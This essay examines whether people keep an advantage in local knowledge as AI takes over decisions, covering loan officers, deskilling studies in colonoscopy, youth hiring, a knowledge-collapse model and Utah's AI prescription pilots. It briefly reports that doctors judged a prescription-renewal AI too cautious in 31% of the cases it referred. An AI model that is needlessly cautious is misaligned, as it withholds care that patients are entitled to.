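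A bank can also divide a decision into parts. Jensen and Meckling, drawing on work by Fama and Jensen, separate the right to propose an action and carry it out from the right to approve it and monitor the results. An AI could propose a loan and a person approve it, or the other way round. The division can also change over time. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a policy that gives an AI more or less authority as evidence about its performance builds up. Under such a policy, a bank could first let the AI decide on small loans, then check how they turned out before raising the limit.

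### An AI on the spot

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote Hayek's remark that local knowledge is useful only if the person who holds it makes the decisions, but they leave out his alternative, which is that others decide with that person's active cooperation. Readers of the shortened quotation can easily forget that the person could supply the knowledge while someone else decides.

Hayek still preferred to let the "man on the spot" decide, and in 1945 that had to be a person. His reasons were that someone on the spot knows about changes directly and can act on them promptly. Both would also apply to an AI agent that worked in one bank branch, read its messages, talked to its clients and followed market prices. The bank could let the agent make the decisions for that town. It would then be decentralised, as Hayek recommended, without a person making the decisions in the branch.

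Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect that even an economy run entirely by AI would leave some decisions to local machines. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and trading programs gain an advantage from being close to an exchange. Contracts between machines would also leave gaps, so a local agent might need the authority to deal with events nobody foresaw. They think local decisions may be especially useful in turbulent periods.

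A delay of a second hardly matters for loan decisions, but a local AI agent would still be useful because it could build up knowledge of one town and act on it without sending everything to headquarters, which could also protect clients' privacy. The agent might still miss things that a manager would hear, but then the case for her would depend on her better access to knowledge rather than on decentralisation alone.

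Drago and Laine offer local AI as an alternative to central planning. They want to tune language models to individuals, so that people can use AI to build on their own tacit knowledge. For example, someone who keeps hearing neighbours wish for a coffee shop might open one before a large company notices the demand. Drago and Laine want each person to own and steer the AI and keep what it earns. But they also expect AI to turn gradually from a tool into an agent to which people delegate, and by then it might be making most of the business decisions. The person's position would then depend on owning the AI, and the law can protect that ownership even if the owner knows nothing useful.

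Limiting AI to giving advice may also reduce total output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models an economy in which AI can acquire tacit knowledge from examples and firms can use that knowledge on as many computers as they can afford. In the model, total output is higher when AI can work on its own than when it can only advise people, and the most knowledgeable people benefit most. The least knowledgeable do better when AI can only give advice, because it then helps them without competing for their work. A society might therefore choose to have people make the decisions to share income more evenly, even if it expected to produce less.

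### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Hayek later made a stronger argument, that competition also brings out knowledge nobody had before. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, distinguishes this creation of new knowledge in Hayek's work from the use of dispersed knowledge. If creating new knowledge is essential, an AI that collected everything people know today would still lack the knowledge that competition has yet to create.

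In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, translated from a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) compares a market to a sporting event. Nobody would hold a race if everyone already knew who would win. Similarly, firms compete because nobody knows in advance which goods people will want or who can make them most cheaply. Hayek adds that much of people's useful knowledge is an ability to detect certain conditions, which they can use effectively only when they can tell from prices what others need. Someone might be good at spotting buildings that would make cheap workshops but have no reason to look until workshop rents rose.

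Buyers may not know in advance what they want either. Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, a blog post about Hayek, asks how much the reader would pay for a can of sparkling water. Most people couldn't say until they were in an airport beside a free water fountain, or had just walked five miles on a hot day. The post concludes that AI can't replace people making choices in markets. For this kind of knowledge, that is a good argument against a planner who tries to work out every preference beforehand, but a weaker one against an AI that runs a kiosk, prices the can and sees who buys it.

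The economist Israel Kirzner thought that entrepreneurs succeed through alertness, which he distinguishes from deliberate search in *Entrepreneurial Discovery and the Competitive Market Process* (1997). A person who searches knows roughly what she is missing, whereas an alert person notices an opportunity that nobody had suspected. The Cosmos Institute essay retells his story of a mother who pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child. She then sees that it is just marbles in a plastic container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but hadn't acted on them.

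The essay uses the story to argue that collecting all the information in an economy would not be enough, since alertness is hard to program. A trading program that compares prices in two markets has only part of the alertness Kirzner meant, because someone has told it what kind of gap to look for. An AI agent with a broader job might notice things nobody asked about, such as delivery vans coming back empty every Thursday. This can fail, as it did when language models overlooked the value of a goat after an apocalypse. But the mother in Kirzner's story failed too, and so did everyone else who could have sold her the toy for less. Alertness is rare among people, so AI would not need to be alert all the time to compete with them.

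Entrepreneurs also have to act before they know whether they are right. *Creativity and/or Alertness* (Kirzner, 1999) describes the simplest entrepreneur as someone who notices that the same good sells at two prices. But when production takes time, the entrepreneur has to judge what people will pay later, and may help shape the future by creating something new. Kirzner accepts that this takes boldness and creativity in practice, but he regards them as psychological qualities that help an entrepreneur see a gap between today's costs and tomorrow's price. On that view, a machine would need to find such gaps and have permission to spend money on them, but it wouldn't need to feel bold.

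The Cosmos Institute essay is right that trying something can create knowledge. If a firm opens a café that stays open until midnight, everyone can see whether customers come. But the result depends on the customers, so it is just as informative if an AI chose the opening hours. The essay also stresses that an entrepreneur who bets wrong loses his own capital. The owners of an AI-run firm would lose theirs too, and the firm would close if it kept making mistakes. So AI firms could take part in discovery as long as they competed for customers who were free to refuse. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe an early attempt, Project Vend, in which Anthropic let a 2025 language model make every key decision for a small online shop. It failed to make a profit, but that result comes from an old model, and new human-run shops often lose money too.

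A more lasting problem is that AI firms might all try the same things. Suppose ten firms each have a 10% chance of hitting on a product that people want. If their ideas are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If all ten use the same model and it gives them the same idea, the chance is only 10%. Different owners, local notes and customers would make their ideas less alike, and AI could make each attempt cheaper, so there might be many more attempts. But a town with ten AI-run cafés could still have less variety than you would expect from ten.

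A large company could produce some of the same knowledge by running its own experiments, such as trying a different menu in each of its thousand cafés. Hayek objects that in an organisation only the managers' knowledge can affect the decisions, and everyone has to serve the same goals. The company would try only the menus that its managers, or their AI, chose. An outsider with an idea the managers considered foolish could test it only by starting a separate firm. This is a good reason to keep markets open to newcomers, whether people or machines.

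Hayek also thought that nobody can measure how well competition discovers things in the cases that matter, because an observer would need to know already what there was to find. He believed the most we can do is compare societies that rely on competition with those that don't. The same difficulty applies to AI-run firms, because a record of the products they launched would show what they found but not what human founders would have found instead. Comparing many AI-run and human-run firms in the same trade would give a rough answer.

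### Reasons that don't depend on knowledge

A society might require human deciders even if AI had all their knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that laws on finance, health, transport and criminal justice may continue to require human oversight, and that doctors, pilots and engineers need professional licences. Even without such laws, many people may want a human judge to pass sentence or a human pilot to land the plane. A defendant may see a sentence as more legitimate if it comes from someone who answers to the public and could be put on trial too.

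Laws of this kind can keep a person involved in a decision without giving her much influence over it. If an officer has two minutes to approve an AI's recommendation and gets into trouble when she disagrees, the AI has most of the real authority even though she has the formal authority. Lawmakers who want a person to decide would also have to give her enough time and information, and protect her when she rejects a recommendation.

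Liability is a weaker reason to keep human deciders than it may seem. Someone harmed by a decision needs somebody to sue, but that needn't be the person who made it. A bank could be liable when its software unlawfully refuses a loan, just as an employer can be liable for what its staff do. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that many of the liability and insurance rules for AI have yet to be written. Those rules could encourage firms to keep human deciders, for instance if a human signature reduced the damages, but they could also make AI the safer choice.

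Many decisions are also about what people want. When Hayek described the economic problem in 1945, he included "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". An AI can learn some of this by asking people or watching what they choose. But people also have a right to settle some things for themselves, even if someone else could predict their choice or make a better one. Suppose the business owner has to decide whether to sell his shop or keep it for his daughter. Even if an AI correctly predicted that he would be happier if he sold, the decision would still be his. His wishes may not be settled until he has to choose.

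This gives people a lasting role in decisions about their own lives and about the goals that organisations should pursue. It is a much weaker reason to keep a human loan officer. The bank manager's wishes shouldn't decide whether the owner gets more time to repay, and the owner might reasonably prefer whichever decision-maker treats him more fairly.

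## Would people's advantage in local knowledge last?

A bank manager learns to read her clients by meeting hundreds of them. If AI takes over most of those meetings, she gets less practice, and the bank may see no reason to train a successor. People can therefore lose their advantage over AI even if the AI doesn't improve.

### Doctors with and without AI

Colonoscopy gives some of the best evidence on whether people lose skill when AI helps them, because hospitals count what doctors find. The doctor moves a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Spotting a flat polyp on video takes training, and doctors can't fully explain how they do it. AI can draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp.

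Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that the doctors found an adenoma (a polyp that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

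The study was not randomized, so a change in season or patient mix could explain some of the fall. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that took years to build. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched the screen less carefully because they had got used to waiting for the box.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

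| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors clearly found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, they did about as well as they had at the start, adjusting for differences between patients, so there was no clear sign that using AI had improved or harmed their skill. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

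This is weaker evidence against a loss of skill than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, almost as bad as the Polish result. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage. That stage came about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. In a hospital where doctors use AI most days, though, the loss could last as long as they keep using it.

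Both studies tested only mild reliance on AI, because the doctors still did every colonoscopy themselves. A loan officer who only approves an AI's recommendations no longer interviews applicants, so she might lose more skill. The loss matters most if the bank keeps her to catch the AI's mistakes.

### Fewer beginners

Skill also disappears when experienced people retire and nobody has learned to replace them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15%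 lower in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young people came from employers hiring fewer of them, not from more of them leaving.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI first replaces codified knowledge, the kind taught in textbooks and written procedures. The 2025 version of their paper, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes, contrasts this with tacit knowledge, "the idiosyncratic tips and tricks that accumulate with experience". The researchers rated how much each occupation relies on each kind of knowledge. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge. The pattern for tacit knowledge remained after they accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, but the one for codified knowledge was no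 longer statistically clear.

However, their measure of tacit knowledge relies heavily on how much work experience and on-the-job training an occupation requires. Experience also brings contacts, authority and many facts that a person could write down. Many tips and tricks are also easy to pass on once somebody thinks to mention them.

It is also uncertain how much of the employment gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 18 percentage points for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, but it halved when they accounted for the share of graduates. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, or AI may have hurt them because it does what graduates learn to do. Exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But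 by then they had only returned to about where they were before the boom, and they kept losing ground for more than three years afterwards.

From 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 points in a national survey, which could be due to chance, compared with 13 in the payroll data. In professional, information and financial services, though, the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. Other researchers attribute more of the gap to remote work, but accounting for remote work made little difference in the payroll data.

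If the decline in hiring continues, fewer people will have ten years' experience in the 2030s. In a model by Enrique Ide, cited in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), firms that automate entry-level tasks interrupt the passing of tacit knowledge from experts to novices. AI might partly make up for this by helping the remaining beginners learn faster. Customer-support agents with an AI assistant performed as well after two months as agents without one did after six. But they may have performed better only while the assistant was on, like the less experienced doctors in Norway.

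### How general knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues' model is about knowledge that people share. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how loans work, and knowledge of one's own circumstances, such as how much debt one's café can afford. In the model, knowing one's circumstances is useless without the general knowledge.

People who make an effort to learn gain both local knowledge and general knowledge that could help others. A café owner who works out why her winter loan caused trouble, for example, learns about her café and about winter loans. She considers only the benefit to her café when she decides how much effort to make, because her contribution to what everyone knows is too small to affect her.

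Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precise it is. L is what everybody's learning adds in one period, and S is how much the world changes, which makes old knowledge less useful. The next period's stock is given by:

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + L) + S

For example, if S is 0.1 and L is 5, a stock of 5 stays at 5, because 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. People learn just enough to replace what goes out of date.

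Now suppose AI gives everyone accurate advice about their own circumstances. People have less reason to find things out for themselves, and L falls to 2.5. The stock drops to about 4.3 after one period, and it would level off at about 3.9 if L stayed at 2.5. But L keeps falling, because knowing one's own circumstances is less useful when general knowledge is poorer. People then make even less effort, and the stock shrinks further.

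Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for learning. If a 1% lower reward reduces their effort by less than 4%, the stock of general knowledge settles at a lower level. If effort falls by more than that, a community that starts below a tipping point eventually loses all its general knowledge, and if the AI's personal advice is accurate enough, every community loses it regardless of where it starts. People would then lack the general knowledge they need to use the AI's excellent advice about their own circumstances.

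People accept better advice because everyone gains from it at first. In the long run, moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off. Sharing general knowledge more widely always helps. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider deliberately making the advice less accurate. According to the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, this policy would start with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI and continue with a permanent cap on its accuracy.

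*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that this policy is politically infeasible and that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds, although the result depends on it. It adds that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies. As partial evidence for the model, it cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The decline suggests people share less in public when they can ask an AI, but they may not know less.

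Another objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself, as it already does in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues include this possibility in an extension of their model. The stock of general knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it, unless AI can fully replace what people contribute. Hollis Robbins criticises the model in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* for having no overlapping generations. In real communities, older people keep what they know and teach it to the young, which could make a collapse less likely.

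The model also assumes that AI can supply the knowledge of particular circumstances, which Hayek thought could not reach a central authority, and that general knowledge depends on people. So even if the model is right, it gives people no lasting advantage in local knowledge.

It may still apply to what a town knows in common. In the model, people share general knowledge only within their group, and a smaller group's knowledge collapses at a lower level of AI accuracy. If a town is such a group, its shared sense of a normal winter for a café could be more fragile than textbook knowledge. Local AI might help. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a different model and find that AI systems trained on local or specialised data improve learning, and that replacing them with one global system makes learning worse in at least one respect.

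### When AI agents deal with each other

People pick up much of their local knowledge by doing business with each other. Hayek's shipper knew about empty holds because he dealt with captains and merchants. If AI agents book the cargo for both sides, information about an empty hold will reach an agent first, and the shipper will learn of it only if he asks or the agent reports it.

Agents could also develop customs of their own. Suppose a fish wholesaler's agent learns that the cannery's agent accepts worse prices on Friday afternoons, except after a late delivery. Other agents adjust, and within a few months the town's fish trade depends on an expectation that no person chose or noticed. This would resemble Collins's collective tacit knowledge, but people would be outside the group that had it. Someone could read the agents' messages, though if there were thousands a day, she would probably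 need another AI to summarise them. A bank manager who used to be able to tell from a supplier's voice that the cannery was in trouble would also lose that clue.

The bank's AI would not automatically have this knowledge either. The wholesaler has good reason to have its agent hide the Friday prices from competitors and lenders. The knowledge would therefore still be dispersed, and Hayek's argument against a central planner would still have force. But people would have no natural advantage in getting it.

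AI agents mostly don't negotiate with each other yet. Personal agents such as Dots and Muse can already send email and make purchases, but buying shoes from a website doesn't involve negotiating with another agent.

Many facts will still originate with people. A business owner's daughter may decide she doesn't want the shop. Customers may stay loyal to an expensive café because its owner was kind to them after a death in the family. After a boat is lost at sea, a town may think it shameful to press the crew's families for their debts. Agents act on what people want, so changes like these will affect the deals they make, and an agent that learns only from past deals will learn of them late.

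But the bank manager has an advantage only if people tell her these things before they tell a machine. The daughter might talk to her own AI agent about the shop months before she talks to her father or his bank. The fact would still come from her, but no banker would need to pass it on. Agents may also change local norms. If they pay every bill on the day it is due, a week's delay that was once normal in the town could start to look like a sign of trouble.

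### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Some organisations plan from the start to reduce human review. In a Utah pilot that began in October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that doctors review its work in three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, doctors review the AI's decisions after it makes them. From then on, they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin.

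Five hundred patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI made a harmful mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance that none of the first 500 would be affected is:

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

The weekly sample would then have to catch the mistake, and it covers only some of the patients.

An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Doctors review its decisions before they take effect for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases, and at least one of two doctors agreed in 97% of those cases, according to figures reposted by Human Progress. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, and in 31% of reviews of those cases the doctor thought it had been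 too cautious.

The 97% figure is easy to reach because one doctor's approval is enough. If each of the two doctors independently disagreed with 17% of the recommendations, both would disagree with only about 3% (0.17² ≈ 0.03). Doctors probably tend to object to the same cases, so each doctor's rate of disagreement is likely to be lower than 17%, but it can't be worked out from the published figure. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though the state has started an independent review.

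Agreement between the AI and a reviewing doctor is also a poor test of whether they are missing local knowledge. Suppose a patient doesn't tell the AI that she is trying to get pregnant, and it prescribes an acne treatment that is unsafe in pregnancy. A doctor who reviews only the record will approve the prescription, while her family doctor might have known about her plans. To find mistakes like this, the company would have to follow up with patients instead of relying on doctors to check the AI's reasoning.

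Nolla remains responsible as the doctors become less involved. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which lasts 12 months, bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output.

A bank could reduce human review in the same way, but it would have to wait longer for evidence. Acne usually gets better or worse within months, while a borrower may take two years to default. If 5% of borrowers default, the first 100 loans would produce only about five defaults to learn from, and the town might have changed by then. So a careful bank would keep its loan officers involved much longer than Utah keeps its doctors involved.

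### What could prolong the advantage or end it sooner

Privacy law could prolong people's advantage by keeping what they hear away from AI. Utah's agreement bars Nolla from selling patients' data or passing it to other companies, with exceptions such as pharmacies and recipients the patient chooses. The ban makes it harder for other companies' AI to learn from these patients but does not stop Nolla's own AI from doing so. A stricter law could forbid companies to train AI on conversations with clients at all.

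People can also refuse to be recorded, as many of Meta's employees tried to do. One person's refusal achieves little if everyone he deals with has an agent that keeps records. Refusing may also put him at a disadvantage. If most borrowers let a lender's AI read their accounts, the lender may suspect that the others have something to hide, and even honest borrowers will feel pressure to agree. Both privacy law and refusal preserve people's advantage by keeping information from AI, so some decisions may be worse, though a society could still think the trade-off worthwhile.

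Deliberately practising without the AI would keep people skilled. A hospital could switch the AI off for some colonoscopies. A bank could have its officers interview some applicants and write down a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. This would also show whether the officers still knew anything useful that the AI did not. Acemoglu and colleagues add that professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, keep people learning even when they have less incentive to learn.

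However, the less experienced doctors in Norway found polyps more often with AI than they had before it, so patients may get worse care when a trainee practises without it. An employer can avoid training beginners by hiring people whom others have trained. If every employer does this, nobody trains beginners, so a profession or a government may have to require that training.

The advantage will end sooner if AI agents keep getting better at learning on the job and more people give those agents access to their messages. It will also end sooner if employers stop hiring beginners or leave experienced staff with nothing to do but approve AI decisions. These changes could reinforce each other. Officers who rarely interview anyone will make worse overrides, which gives the bank a better reason to ignore their overrides and less reason to train new officers.

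AI is likely to erode people's advantage faster than they forget what they know. People now in mid-career will keep much of their knowledge for another 20 years, while AI companies release better models every few months. But a bank that lets its last experienced officers retire can't quickly reverse that decision if the AI misses something, because new officers would need years of meetings with clients to learn what the retired officers knew.
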